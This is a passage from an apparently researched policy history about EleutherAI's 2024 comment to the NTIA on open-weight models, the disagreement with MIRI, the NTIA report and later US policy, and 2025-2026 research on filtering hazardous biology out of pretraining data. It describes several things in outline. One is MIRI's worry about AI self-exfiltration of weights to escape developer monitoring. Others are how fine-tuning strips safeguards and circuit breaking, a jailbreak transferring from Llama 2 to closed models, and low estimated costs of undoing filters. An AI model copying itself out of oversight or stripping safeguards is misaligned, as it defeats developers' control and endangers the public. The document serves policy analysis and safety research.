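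MIRI did not think a threshold based on computing power would work for long. The computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months, according to its comment. At that rate, a model that took 10^26 operations to train in 2024 would take an eighth as many two years later, well under the order's threshold. MIRI worried that dangerous models would fall below the threshold, so it wanted regulators to be able to lower it quickly. The joint letter's signatories also asked for better measures of risk than computing power, because they worried that it has little to do with a model's effects on society.

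### The dangers one by one

The Open Source Initiative's summary and the NTIA's endnotes do not attribute to EleutherAI a position on any particular danger, and they are too brief to show whether the comment accepted, rejected or did not address each one. The joint letter gives the institute's view on a few points, and two texts Biderman signed in her own name give hers.

MIRI thought that biological, chemical and nuclear weapons were among the most severe near-term risks. It wrote that a language model can be more useful than a search engine because the model can combine information from many places and explain it at the user's level. The joint letter addressed the subject only in a footnote, which quoted the view that it may be best to stop such threats at a later stage, for example by screening people who buy synthetic DNA. In a personal letter, Biderman wanted strong evidence before any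 requirements were placed on developers.

The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security gave the NTIA an example that supports MIRI's argument. Less than a month after the release of Evo, an open model trained on DNA sequences, someone had fine-tuned it on data about the protein shells of viruses that infect humans. Nobody reported any harm, but the case shows that other people can add what a developer chose to leave out of training. With 7 billion parameters, Evo was too small to meet Biden's definition.

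The other severe near-term risk MIRI named was cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, because AI could reduce the labour they require. Biderman had just co-written the paper by Kapoor and colleagues, which judged the marginal risk in this area to be low, based on assumptions about future defences. The institute may have shared her view, but neither letter discusses cyberattacks.

Disinformation is the one danger on which EleutherAI took a clear position, through the joint letter. To illustrate marginal risk, the signatories wrote that anyone who claims open models make disinformation campaigns easier must compare them with closed image generators and Photoshop. They also quoted researchers who think the cost of producing false content does not limit such campaigns. MIRI, by contrast, listed misinformation among the present dangers because, it argued, automation would make campaigns much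 cheaper. The signatories have the better argument if distribution is the main expense, but their evidence dated from 2023, when few automated systems could run fake accounts by themselves.

MIRI did not discuss abusive images, and wrote that it would generally leave risks outside its expertise to others. Biderman's letter had demanded more evidence but made an exception for sexual imagery. Thorn, a charity that fights child sexual abuse, told the NTIA that offenders were already using open models to produce abuse material. This may be one of the cases the joint letter's signatories had in mind when they conceded that openness can make things worse.

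MIRI's main concern was loss of human control, which the joint letter does not address. The paper that Biderman co-wrote had excluded it as speculative. MIRI worried in particular about self-exfiltration, in which an AI system copies its own weights to a place where its developer cannot monitor it. It did not think that current models could do this. Large developers might eventually learn to prevent it, but publishing the weights of a capable model would in effect already put it outside its developer's control, and smaller, less careful groups would run it without the necessary precautions.

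### The disagreement

EleutherAI and MIRI agreed on several points despite their different conclusions. Both thought that outside researchers needed access to models, and MIRI accepted that openness had helped research. If the joint letter represents EleutherAI's view, neither wanted the government to rely on computing power alone for long. They also had little reason to disagree about the models of 2024.

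EleutherAI and its co-signatories wanted evidence of harm from those who would restrict open models, while MIRI wanted evidence of safety from those who would release them, arguing that developers should not be allowed to impose extreme risks on a public that has not consented. In practice neither side could meet the other's demand, because nobody can measure the harm done by a model that does not yet exist, and there was no way to prove that a powerful model was safe.

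The choice of default therefore depends on which mistake is worse. Wrongly restricting a model like GPT-J is clearly worse than wrongly releasing it, since the research is valuable and the danger slight, but the reverse is true of a model that might help someone start a pandemic. EleutherAI used similar reasoning in 2021 when it promised to withhold a model of unprecedented size, and MIRI's rule applies that reasoning to every developer.

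EleutherAI drew its examples from existing models, while MIRI wanted a rule in place before dangerous models arrived. MIRI's reassurance applied only to the models of March 2024.

MIRI wrote that a model's release cannot be undone, and the accounts of EleutherAI's comment include no objection to this. MIRI mentioned two lines of research that might reduce the problem: making models that run only on certain chips, and making models that resist fine-tuning for harmful purposes. It called the second promising, and EleutherAI's own researchers later took it up. MIRI thought such resistance could make a model safe to release if the model started out without dangerous abilities, but could not help if it already had them.

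To preserve research, MIRI proposed that the government use the National AI Research Resource, the public computing plan that Biderman had promoted in the Senate, to let researchers study the internals of powerful models without receiving the weights. This would address much of EleutherAI's complaint about closed models, but researchers would depend on continued permission. Biderman had told the senators about academics who lost access to a Google system when their project ended. MIRI's proposal would work only if someone other than the developer decided who got access.

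### A hospital that runs its own model

EleutherAI had in mind users like a hospital that wants a language model to summarise patients' notes. If the hospital uses a closed model, it must send confidential records to another company, which may also change the model or its filters without asking. If it downloads an open model, it can keep the records on its own machines, fine-tune the model on its own notes, and remove a filter that blocks necessary discussion of overdoses. It can also keep using the version it has tested for as long as it likes. If the developer has published the training data, the hospital, or more realistically a researcher working for it, can check the data for discredited medical advice.

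MIRI would not object to the hospital's use of an open model, but its concern was that a developer cannot publish weights for hospitals alone. MIRI wanted developers to monitor what users ask, what the model answers and how people fine-tune it, and nobody can do that when the model runs on a private machine, whether a hospital's or a criminal's. OpenAI told the NTIA that it had recently worked with Microsoft to find and cut off state-backed hackers who were using its models, which would have been impossible if the hackers had run the models on their own hardware.

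MIRI suggested that other AI systems could monitor the queries automatically, so that no person would need to read them. That might satisfy some hospitals, but not one whose rules forbid the records to leave the building.

Both MIRI's position and EleutherAI's would let the hospital have a 2024 model. If a later model could give real help to someone making a biological weapon, MIRI would not let the developer publish it, however useful it was in hospitals. EleutherAI's stated reasons for openness would all still apply, and nothing in the accounts of its comment explains what would outweigh them.

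Summarising notes does not require a top model, so the hospital might manage with an older or smaller open one, and a restriction on only the most capable models would then barely affect it. EleutherAI's privacy argument is therefore much stronger against a broad restriction than a narrow one. It works somewhat better against a narrow one if the hospital wants help with difficult diagnoses, because a model that knows a great deal about infectious disease is useful to doctors for some of the same reasons that it is dangerous.

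The developer could also install a private copy on the hospital's machines under a contract, since the hospital needs the weights but doesn't need them to be public. MIRI saw a danger here too, because each additional copy is another place to steal the weights from and adds people who could leak them. The hospital would also be tied to one supplier, would probably pay more, and could no longer rely on outside researchers to find the model's faults.

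If a serious danger were discovered after publication, the hospital and every other responsible user could delete their copies the same afternoon, but the people most likely to misuse the model would keep theirs.

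## July 2024: the NTIA's report and US policy after it

At the end of July 2024 the NTIA sent President Biden its report on open-weight models. The agency found that the evidence was "not sufficient" to show either that restrictions were warranted or that they never would be. Developers could keep publishing weights while the government monitored the risks and prepared to intervene. EleutherAI had told the agency that restrictions would do more harm than good. The NTIA agreed about the models of 2024 but declined to adopt that view as a general rule.

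### How the NTIA weighed the risks

The agency compared three policies: restricting the weights of dual-use foundation models, monitoring the field and building the capacity to respond, and accepting or even subsidising openness. It rejected restriction partly because a ban would cut off the research that might show whether a ban was needed, and it rejected a hands-off policy because officials would struggle to see a danger developing.

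The NTIA wrote that no model of the time, open or closed, gave people more help with weapons than the internet already did. It thought models trained on confidential or specialised data might. It also pointed out that someone with a design still needs the skill and equipment to produce the pathogen or chemical. It called the added risk from hacking unclear and expected the main near-term effect to be on scam emails and similar tricks. It found that researchers disagreed about disinformation.

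The report's firmest finding was that open models had increased the risk of sexual images of children and of adults who had not consented, beyond the risk from closed models and older technology. The volume of these images threatened to overwhelm police and online platforms. But the models responsible were too small for the report to cover. The NTIA counted this as a drawback of restricting the larger models, because a ban on those would not address this harm. Closed models also contribute to the problem. One produced the fake images of Taylor Swift that spread in early 2024.

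The NTIA gave loss of human control, MIRI's main worry, little more than an endnote. It called the risk "as-yet speculative" because AI agents could not yet carry out complex or open-ended tasks on their own. It added that open models complicate matters, since users can remove safeguards and give a model more permissions than its developer intended. The reassurance about agents soon became outdated, as they now work through long software projects unaided.

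The NTIA's *Background* chapter sets a stricter test of marginal risk than Kapoor and colleagues had proposed. A risk counts only if it is greater for open-weight models than for closed ones, greater for large foundation models than for smaller models or other technology, and greater for future models than for those already public. The requirement about future models makes sense for a ban, because a ban cannot reach weights that people have already downloaded. But it also means that each release changes the baseline for judging the next. The agency warned that releasing an unsafe model is not wise just because equally unsafe ones exist, but it gave no rule for applying the warning.

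The NTIA also admitted that evidence strong enough to justify a restriction might appear only after developers had released the dangerous models. It hoped to avoid this problem by monitoring closed models first.

### Collecting evidence, evaluating it and acting

The NTIA wanted standard tests and audits for both open and closed models, compulsory where appropriate. It cared most about closed models that were ahead of every open one, because open models tend to acquire the same abilities later. The US AI Safety Institute, a new body in the Commerce Department, planned to test leading models before and after release. The NTIA also wanted independent researchers to have access to some closed models. For each danger, officials would keep a file of indicators, a threshold for each indicator, and a set of possible responses.

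They would then measure what the report called the "policymaking runway", the time between a closed model gaining an ability and an open model matching it. They would also need better ways of deciding which models to watch. Biden's order had used size, but the NTIA noted that Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 beat the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 on several tests. It listed ten factors to consider, including training data, number of users, and performance on particular tasks.

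If the marginal risks came to substantially outweigh the marginal benefits, the government could ban a class of models, allow access only through a hosted service, or forbid platforms to distribute the weights. It could also leave the weights unrestricted and instead control dangerous materials or improve email filters.

An appendix to the report gives the example of a model that helps someone build a weapon. Officials would ask how much training a person needs to build it with the model's help, and how hard the materials are to get. If only people with doctorates could build it, using heavily regulated materials, officials would do nothing. If someone with a master's degree could build it with legally unrestricted materials from a specialist supplier, officials would consider restricting either the models or the materials. If an average person could build it, even with tightly controlled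 materials, the only response listed is to restrict the models. The NTIA offered these values as an illustration and left specialists to set the real ones.

Whether this plan could work in time depends on how far open models lag behind closed ones. If testers found in January that a closed model had crossed the threshold, officials would have until the middle of the following year if the lag were a year and a half, as the Center for AI Policy had told the agency. They would have until September if it were eight months, Stability AI's figure for GPT-3.5. Federal agencies often need longer than that to write a rule, and foreign developers would not have to obey it. The NTIA recognised that restrictions would depend heavily on other countries adopting them too. It also conceded that the government could not yet monitor or respond to many of these risks, so the plan relied on staff and expertise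 that officials still had to assemble.

### The counterpoints

The report also contains some of the best arguments against EleutherAI's position. Users can get around the safeguards on closed models too, but the developer can screen what they send and add safety examples to any fine-tuning. The NTIA found that these methods do not reliably work once people have the weights, so an open-weight model has fewer safeguards to begin with, and users can remove the ones it has.

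A developer also cannot take the weights back after releasing them. The French company Mistral, for example, released its Mixtral model through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system that no single party controls. The NTIA thought legal demands might help remove the largest models, because people tend to run them in commercial data centres, but would be much less effective for a model that fits on a laptop.

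Open weights can also help people attack closed models. The NTIA cited research finding that a method of defeating Llama 2's safeguards also worked on GPT-4 and Claude. This complicates EleutherAI's argument that open weights improve safety research, because attackers can learn from the same experiments as defenders. Developers of closed models can also benefit if they learn of a weakness in time to fix it.

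Some respondents told the agency that outside researchers did not need public weights. MIRI and the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute, suggested giving them controlled access instead, to keep many of the benefits and reduce some of the risks. The NTIA reported this in an endnote but did not settle whether controlled access would be enough.

### What EleutherAI asked for and what it got

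The requests below come from different documents, only one of which was the institute's own comment.

| Request | Who made it | The NTIA's response |
|---|---|---|
| Leave open weights unrestricted | EleutherAI's comment | Agreed for the present, but kept restrictions as an option |
| Protect research that needs open weights | EleutherAI's comment | Agreed, and counted the loss of research as a cost of restrictions |
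| Recognise the value of cheap, private use | EleutherAI's comment | Agreed, with doubts about the effect on competition |
| Treat the lag behind closed models as hard to predict | EleutherAI's comment | Noted the view, but made the lag a main indicator |
| Judge open models by marginal risk and benefit | Joint letter | Adopted |
| Find better measures than computing power | Joint letter | Adopted |
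| Rule out export controls | Joint letter | Kept them as a possibility |
| Fund public computing for researchers | Biderman's Senate statement | Supported |

The NTIA doubted that open weights alone would reduce the largest companies' dominance in the most advanced models, because training them costs so much. It warned that a handful of open models might make the market look more competitive than it was. It expected open models to help competition most among the products built on top of them. That benefit is too narrow to resolve EleutherAI's complaint that a few companies control the technology. Biderman's request for public computing addresses the cost of training more directly. But the NTIA noted that the $2.6 billion planners had requested for the National AI Research Resource over six years was far less than the $7 billion or more that Meta would spend on processors in 2024 alone.

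The disagreement about the lag is smaller than it looks, because EleutherAI doubted that anyone could forecast it, but officials can still measure it for past models. Those measurements would be a poor guide if funding suddenly changed. An unexpected surge in funding would be more dangerous than a collapse because it would leave officials less time to prepare.

The NTIA's discussion of the Constitution cited both respondents who thought free-speech law protects model weights and Alan Rozenshtein's argument against a general right to distribute them. The NTIA suggested that a restriction based on what a model can do, such as evading human control, would face fewer legal challenges than one based on expression. That would be a fairly good approach for a government that wanted the kind of rule MIRI favors.

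### Where the report names EleutherAI

The report's main text names EleutherAI once, in a list of seven developers that had released model weights. The list also includes Meta, Google and Microsoft, and the NTIA said that being listed implied neither praise nor blame. The other references to EleutherAI's work are in the endnotes, which quote a comment from Stability AI that mentions GPT-J. One endnote also cites Nora Belrose's work on removing a chosen concept from a language model as an example of research that open weights allow.

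Four endnotes in the NTIA's report cite EleutherAI's comment. One cites it as a dissenting view on the lag, alongside similar doubts from Meta and Hugging Face. The other three support statements that some studies need deeper access than closed models offer, that restrictions could slow work on safety, and that they could hamper research on foundation models generally. The NTIA did not cite the comment on cost, privacy or users' control over their own systems, though it accepted much of what EleutherAI had written about them.

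### Whether the comment made a difference

In April the NTIA (2024) said that public comments would help inform its report, and it later reported that its findings rested "in large part" on public feedback. But Aaronson (2025), who studies AI governance at George Washington University, wrote in *Talking to a Brick Wall* that the agency did not respond to the comments and included no details about them in its report.

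That overstates the case, because the NTIA quoted dozens of respondents by name in the endnotes and noted in the main text that they generally agreed on the marginal-risk test. But it did not explain why it accepted one argument and rejected another, or say how many respondents took each side. EleutherAI could see that officials had read at least part of its comment, but not whether it had changed anyone's mind.

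Aaronson also found that the respondents were a poor sample of the public. The agency had asked about 52 questions, and most people answered one or two. Few consumers took part, and most of those who gave their names had a direct stake in the outcome. Most respondents seemed to support open-source AI, with some worries about the risks, but in a 2023 YouGov poll of 1,128 people, only 23% supported open-sourcing powerful models and 47% opposed it. The poll came from the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, which favours stricter regulation, and the word "powerful" may have put some people off.

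Many other respondents had made the same main request as EleutherAI. The Center for Data Innovation (2024), a Washington think tank, urged the government not to restrict open models and compared such restrictions to past attempts to control encryption. MLCommons, an industry group that develops tests for AI systems, argued that the whole field could become safer only if developers were free to release weights. Its safety group included both companies that published their weights and some that did not. Public Knowledge, which campaigns for an open internet, praised the report on the day it came out and said the report matched the group's own advice on flexible regulation.

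Public Knowledge also said the report had found too little evidence to justify restrictions. That is accurate, but it leaves out the report's conclusion that restrictions might be appropriate later.

The NTIA would very probably have reached the same conclusion if EleutherAI had written nothing. In an endnote, the agency listed 17 comments that supported a marginal-risk test, including those from Microsoft, Meta and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. EleutherAI's comment is not among them, but one of the 17 is the letter published by Stanford HAI (2024), which Biderman signed in her own name. The endnote also cites the joint letter that EleutherAI signed and the paper by Kapoor and colleagues.

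The NTIA cited that paper in about fifteen endnotes and quoted its definition of marginal risk in the main text. Biderman and Skowron co-wrote it, though others led the work. EleutherAI's staff probably influenced the report more by helping to write this widely used paper than the institute did by answering the consultation. EleutherAI's earlier work mattered too, since its models had made possible some of the research that respondents cited. Comparing the institute's comment with the report would not reveal either kind of influence.

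### After the change of government

The Biden administration took the same approach in its last days. In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security introduced the first export controls on model weights. They covered closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The bureau exempted open-weight models, as it thought their benefits outweighed their risks at the time. In May the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the whole rule.

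President Trump had revoked Biden's executive order on 20 January, his first day in office. The order had never restricted open weights, so revoking it did not change developers' freedom to release them. It mainly weakened the monitoring plan. The order had required companies to give the government some of their safety test results for the largest models, which the NTIA had counted as a first step in collecting evidence. The report's recommendations had no legal force, and Biden, who had asked for them, was no longer president.

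The new administration set out its policy in *America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published in July 2025. The administration promised a supportive environment for open-source and open-weight models and left the decision to release a model to its developer. It also wanted researchers to have more computing power through the National AI Research Resource, and it told the NTIA to help small and medium-sized businesses adopt open models. Of the three policies the NTIA had compared a year earlier, this was closest to promoting openness.

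The White House gave reasons that EleutherAI had also given. Start-ups could build on open models without depending on one supplier, organisations with sensitive data could run the models themselves, and academics needed the weights and training data to do rigorous experiments. But the administration had received more than 10,000 public comments of its own, and these arguments were common by then, so the resemblance is even weaker evidence of EleutherAI's influence than the NTIA's report is.

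The administration also wanted American open models to become the world's standard before Chinese ones did, a motive EleutherAI did not share. The NTIA had mentioned this advantage in 2024, when it could still write that many American open models were better than most closed models from other countries. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released an open-weight model that rivalled some of the best American systems, which made the competition much more urgent. Support based on competition is less secure for an institute that studies other developers' models, because it gives a government no reason to protect access to Chinese ones, and that access came into question in 2026.

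Some of the NTIA's plan survived in another form. The administration renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and had it continue testing leading models for national security threats. In September 2025 the centre published a comparison of DeepSeek's models with American ones, including the open-weight gpt-oss, and found it much easier to get DeepSeek's to comply with harmful requests. The NTIA had wanted this kind of evidence about open models, although the centre's aim was to compare countries rather than to measure the lag between open and closed systems.

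The Action Plan did not adopt the thresholds at which the government would consider restricting weights. Meanwhile, closed models were beginning to show the warning signs that the NTIA had told officials to look for. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific training make biological or chemical weapons. OpenAI took a similar precaution with its ChatGPT agent in July. By the NTIA's reasoning, officials now had a period in which to prepare before open models gained the same abilities.

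## 2025: safety measures built into open models

The NTIA warned in 2024 that users can remove the safeguards from an open-weight model. In August 2025, researchers from EleutherAI, the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, published an attempt to build a safeguard that users could not remove. They kept text about dangerous biology out of the training data so that the model would have no such knowledge for users to recover.

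O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) described the experiment in *Deep Ignorance*, a paper for the machine learning conference ICLR. Kyle O'Brien of EleutherAI led the filtering and training, Stephen Casper of the UK institute led the attacks on the finished models, and Stella Biderman had the original idea. EleutherAI also published an article about the study, which is a better guide to EleutherAI's own position because it notes that the partners may not share its views.

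### Why added safeguards fail once weights are public

Developers usually add safeguards after training a model on a vast collection of text. They teach the model to refuse certain requests and run separate software that screens users' inputs and the model's answers, but the dangerous knowledge stays in the weights. EleutherAI's article *Deep Ignorance* points out that these safeguards can plausibly work only when people reach the model through a service the developer monitors.

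Anyone with the weights can skip the screening software and fine-tune the refusals away. Researchers had designed sturdier safeguards for this situation, but O'Brien and colleagues concluded from earlier studies that several hundred steps of fine-tuning, or fewer, consistently undid them. (In each step, the software adjusts the weights once after processing a small batch of text.)

Users can even remove safeguards by accident. Circuit breaking, one of the best existing safeguards, trains a model to scramble its internal signals when a forbidden subject comes up. It failed after fine-tuning on harmless encyclopedia text.

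Biderman had criticised closed models' filters before the Senate in 2023. In 2025, EleutherAI treated the weakness of these filters as a problem for open models too, because companies had designed the techniques for their own services.

### How the filter chose documents

The team needed a subject they could write about openly, so they chose WMDP-Bio, a public exam of about 1,270 multiple-choice questions on biology that someone might need to know before attempting a biological weapon. The answers are harmless in themselves. The exam comes with 24,453 scientific papers on the same subjects, which gave the team examples of what to remove.

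In the first stage, a large language model went through 15,231 of the papers and listed technical terms that rarely appear in ordinary text. The team kept a term only if papers on the hazardous subjects accounted for at least 40% of its appearances, which left 6,178 terms. Software then searched more than 400 million training documents and flagged those containing two or more of the terms, about 8% of the total.

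The second stage was a classifier, a small language model trained on almost 200,000 labelled examples to tell the hazardous subjects from everything else. It processed only the flagged documents, so that harmless ones could go back into the training data. Together, the two stages used less than 1% as much computing power as training.

The word list is crude. In a test that included ordinary web pages, it caught 98% of the documents on hazardous subjects, but more than half of what it flagged was harmless. Its terms include "inactivated vaccine" and "memory b cells", which are common in ordinary medical writing.

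O'Brien and colleagues compared two main filters. The strong filter deleted every document the word list flagged, about 8% of those in the main training stage and 9% of those in a shorter final stage that contained more science. The weak filter deleted the same documents from the main stage but used the classifier in the final stage, where it removed only about 5%.

They then trained models from scratch on the filtered and unfiltered text. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters, used the same design as one of the Pythia models, and was trained on 550 billion tokens (the word fragments that a model processes). Only the data differed, so the team could attribute differences in what the models learned to the filter.

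### What the filtered models still knew

Models can score well above chance on WMDP-Bio without the knowledge it tests. Choosing the longest answer every time gets 46% right, and three other language models all answered 405 of the questions correctly without seeing the question. The team dropped those 405 and kept the other 868. They also ran a harder version that never shows the model the four options together and instead compares the probability the model assigns to each. Guessing gets about 25% on either test.

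| Model | Multiple choice | Harder version | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |

On the harder version, filtering lowered the score to roughly what guessing would produce. On multiple choice, the unfiltered model scored 18 points above guessing, and the model with the weak filter still scored 9 points above it. Part of that remaining advantage may be skill at multiple-choice tests, which a filter would not remove. Even so, EleutherAI's statement that its best filters reduced scores to "near-random chance" fits only the harder version.

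The unfiltered model also had limited knowledge. The team stopped training it when it scored 50% on the full exam, to save money for the filtering experiments. Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model of similar size, scored 65% on the 868 questions. A developer of a strong model would therefore have more knowledge to remove.

Filtering barely changed general ability. The weak filter's apparent gain comes almost entirely from one test, on predicting the last word of a passage, so it probably isn't a real benefit. The effect on useful biology is less clear, because the team measured school and college biology separately but left out virology and medical genetics, which overlap too much with the hazardous questions. A hospital that wants help diagnosing infections would care most about that overlap.

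### Attacks by fine-tuning

The team then attacked its own models by fine-tuning them on the scientific papers that had supplied the exam questions. The attack ran for 10,000 steps and about 305 million tokens. None of the ten earlier studies in the team's comparison had run an attack for more than 3,000 steps.

After fine-tuning, the filtered models had learned some of the missing material but still scored below the unfiltered model. The model with circuit breaking returned to the unfiltered model's level after a little fine-tuning. O'Brien and colleagues concluded that filtering was more than ten times as resistant to fine-tuning as safeguards added after training. Fine-tuning on encyclopedia text, which had undone the circuit breaking, did not improve the filtered models' scores.

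The researchers also tried to make a filtered model more resistant by training it on false biology. They had another language model rewrite scientific papers to include errors, then mixed these into the final stage of training. The model's scores on tests of hazardous knowledge often rose instead, perhaps because the false papers still taught it the vocabulary and made the tests easier to pass using shortcuts.

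The researchers acknowledged that 300 million tokens is not very much. Anyone able to run a hundred training steps can run thousands more for little extra money. They expected getting good data to be the real obstacle, and noted that creating the WMDP exams and datasets had cost over $200,000. That figure includes the exam questions, so the data alone cost less.

EleutherAI wrote that filtering should resist tampering but would not withstand unlimited amounts of good data. It hoped that "resistance is sufficient for data-scarce actors", a category that excludes a well-organised group with scientific training, the kind of attacker people fear most in biology.

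### When the prompt supplies the missing facts

A model can also use information it never learned if someone puts it in the prompt. To test this, the team generated 1,000 new questions from summaries of biology papers. The filtered models did little better than guessing without the summary, but came close to the unfiltered model when the prompt included it.

Circuit breaking helped here because it disrupts the model's handling of the subject wherever the facts come from. But fine-tuning removes circuit breaking, and no safeguard or combination tested withstood an attack that used both fine-tuning and the summary.

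This problem matters more each year because many models now search the web. In a 2025 footnote, O'Brien and colleagues played it down with an argument about marginal risk. They reasoned that if a search tool can find the information, a person could use the tool directly, so the model would add little.

O'Brien has since withdrawn it. In autumn 2026, he wrote in *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, a series of posts on the forum LessWrong, that he had focused too much on the chatbots of mid-2025. He knows how to code but still gets "tremendous uplift" from AI agents that run his experiments day and night. By the same reasoning, someone who already has the papers might still gain a lot from a model that can work through them.

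A reader of O'Brien's original 2025 summary had raised the related objection that a capable enough model could work out the missing facts from general chemistry and physics. Preventing that would mean removing the science that makes the model useful. The 6.9-billion-parameter models were too weak to test this, and the reader suspected that filtering might work on them but fail on later ones.

### Behaviour that needs no special knowledge

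Filtering seems much less effective at changing how a model behaves than what it knows. In *Safety Pretraining* (2025), Maini, Goyal and colleagues built safety into the first stage of training, partly by filtering out harmful and toxic text. O'Brien and colleagues attacked two of the resulting 1.7-billion-parameter models, one filtered and one not. On average, filtering made the models only slightly more resistant to fine-tuning. When the prompt contained examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests, the filtered model did worse, scoring 0.85 for harmful compliance against 0.67 for the unfiltered one.

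The researchers speculated that filtering works better for precise facts, which come from a small share of the training documents, than for tendencies such as rudeness or a willingness to help with anything. Those tendencies require no special knowledge, so a model can pick them up from almost any part of its training data. This explanation fits both sets of results.

If they are right, filtering does little about several dangers raised in the dispute over open models. Connor Leahy and MIRI worry about systems that pursue their own goals, a risk that depends more on general ability and behaviour than on a few facts. The study also covered only text models, so its findings do not apply directly to image generators, where the NTIA had found the clearest added harm.

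*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) suggests that filters might reduce the risk of misaligned AI, for example by removing stories about AI systems that misbehave or descriptions of how researchers test for deception. This is a hypothesis, and a developer who acted on it would also remove much of the public discussion of AI safety from the training data.

### Later tests of filtering

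O'Brien noted in 2025 that Anthropic had published a filtering study with similar results and that OpenAI had reported negative results. *Shaping capabilities* acknowledges that filtering is hard when the same information has good and bad uses, but still considers it a safer option while safeguards added after training remain weak. It also suggests that developers of closed models could offer a filtered version to the public and a complete one to trusted users. Developers who release weights cannot separate users this way.

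Other researchers, some of them from the UK AI Security Institute, then looked more closely at how long the protection lasts (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026, *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*). They studied protein language models, which learn from protein sequences instead of text and can predict how a mutation will affect a protein. They trained models of five sizes, with and without data on viral proteins.

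The filter worked better on larger models. From the smallest size to the largest, filtered models improved only 36% as much as unfiltered models at predicting mutations in viral proteins, but 99% as much for other proteins. Restoring the lost ability in the largest model, which has 3 billion parameters, nevertheless took at most about $80 of computing time. Maiwald and colleagues also estimated that undoing the filter in the EleutherAI study would cost less than $100 for an attacker with suitable data and the skill to use it. The attacks in that study had not fully undone the filter, so $100 may be slightly too low, but even a much higher cost would still be small.

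The cost of undoing the filter rose with the size of the protein model, roughly in proportion between the two largest models. If that continued, undoing it in a model a thousand times larger would cost tens of thousands of dollars, enough to deter most individuals but not a state or a well-funded group. Nobody has tested this at such sizes, and language models may behave differently.

Evidence on Evo 2, an open biological model, is also discouraging. Its developers had left out the genomes of viruses that infect humans and other complex organisms. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) reports that the model's internal signals still contained information about how dangerous particular flu viruses were, which researchers could read without fine-tuning the model. Evo 2 beat the general language model used for comparison by 77%, but without an unfiltered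 Evo 2, it is unclear how much information the filtering had removed.

The most direct challenge came from Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), who retested two of EleutherAI's models in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*. They attributed most of the apparent resistance to how the weights represented the model, rather than to the missing knowledge. They also proved, with a constructed example, that a model with no information about a subject can still learn it in a single step. Showing that the information is absent therefore does not guarantee slow relearning.

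The proof is a strong objection to any promise that filtering makes a model safe, but the retest is weaker evidence for the claim that filtering adds no resistance. The retest covered only short attacks, with three runs per condition. On questions that the attack had not trained on, the filtered model still scored 54% after the attack, compared with 60% for the unfiltered model, though with so few runs that difference could be chance.

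In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) tried to strengthen filtering by alternating ordinary training on filtered text with steps that push the model away from the unwanted subject, using medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for that subject. For a model with 1 billion parameters, an attacker then needed more than 20 times as much fine-tuning text to match an unfiltered model as with filtering alone. Multiplying the estimate of under $100 by 20 would still give less than $2,000, though the two figures come from different models and tests.

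The 2026 survey by Casper and colleagues, including O'Brien, treats the choice of training data as a key way to make models safer, because models acquire most of their core knowledge in the first stage of training and later changes rarely remove it. But it lists resistance to harmful fine-tuning among the unsolved technical problems. Its writers came from organizations including Hugging Face, which distributes open models, and the Center for AI Safety.

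### Filtering in a commercial model

In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model in the 3-trillion-parameter class, more than 400 times the size of EleutherAI's. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), the company removed hacking-related data from the training text and later training exercises but kept general programming data. It planned to publish the weights by 4 November.

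On Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the model scored 81.0%, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without these measures. The model still outperformed its predecessor. Moonshot said it aimed not to release weights that would extend "the absolute frontier of cyber capability", a standard that depends on what other companies' models can already do.

The company had reason to try something new because the safeguards on its earlier model, Kimi K3, had not stopped the model from attempting offensive hacking in British and American government tests, according to NIST, the US standards agency. On average, Kimi K3 completed 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a corporate network, while the strongest American models completed 28.5.

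Hacking may be harder to filter than biology because it overlaps with ordinary programming, and O'Brien said in 2025 that separating the two was "plausibly difficult". He called Moonshot's results "pretty weak" and worried that headlines about the reduction would hide how small it was. The score fell by about a tenth, whereas EleutherAI's filter had cut scores on its harder biology test to the level of guessing. Moonshot's figures are also for the model as released, so they do not show how much of the lost ability fine-tuning would restore.

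### The accelerator with FAR.AI

Few outsiders can run experiments like EleutherAI's. Training one model took about 15,600 hours of processor time, and the contract for all the training runs cost $476,000, about a sixth of the institute's income in 2024. CoreWeave, a partner since EleutherAI was a volunteer group, donated processors for developing the filters.

EleutherAI argued that cost had kept most academics and nonprofits away from the subject. Companies had the money but kept their methods secret, partly for fear of copyright suits, as Biderman had told the Senate. Several had mentioned filtering their data without publishing how they did it, how much they removed, or what difference it made.

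EleutherAI lists the Open-Weight Pretraining Safety Accelerator, its joint programme with FAR.AI, among its programmes for the wider research community, beside its annual mentoring scheme. The accelerator focuses on pretraining, the stage at which the 2025 study had intervened. Two people from FAR.AI already had links to this work: Adam Gleave had discussed the study with its authors, and Kellin Pelrine had co-written the survey of technical problems. The programme gives EleutherAI a more practical role in the policy dispute, because it organises the safety research that EleutherAI had told officials open models make possible.

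EleutherAI also gave other researchers the means to check its results. Its model card for *deep ignorance unfiltered* describes 18 models, one trained on unfiltered text and 17 with filters or other safeguards. Models from the main stage of training have 101 checkpoints. *Bergson* (2026), a paper on software that traces what a model has learned back to specific training text, used one of them. The researchers identified the tenth of some training text that contributed most to hazardous knowledge and retrained the model without it. This raised its error on the biology test 21 times as much as leaving out a random tenth. More precise filters of this kind might remove less text about ordinary medicine.

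Rosati and colleagues used the same release for their criticism because they needed both a filtered and an unfiltered model. That supports EleutherAI's long-standing claim that outsiders can check safety work only if they have the weights. The released models were weaker than other open models of their size, so this example does not show that outsiders need the weights of very capable models.

### A concession, or a way to keep models open

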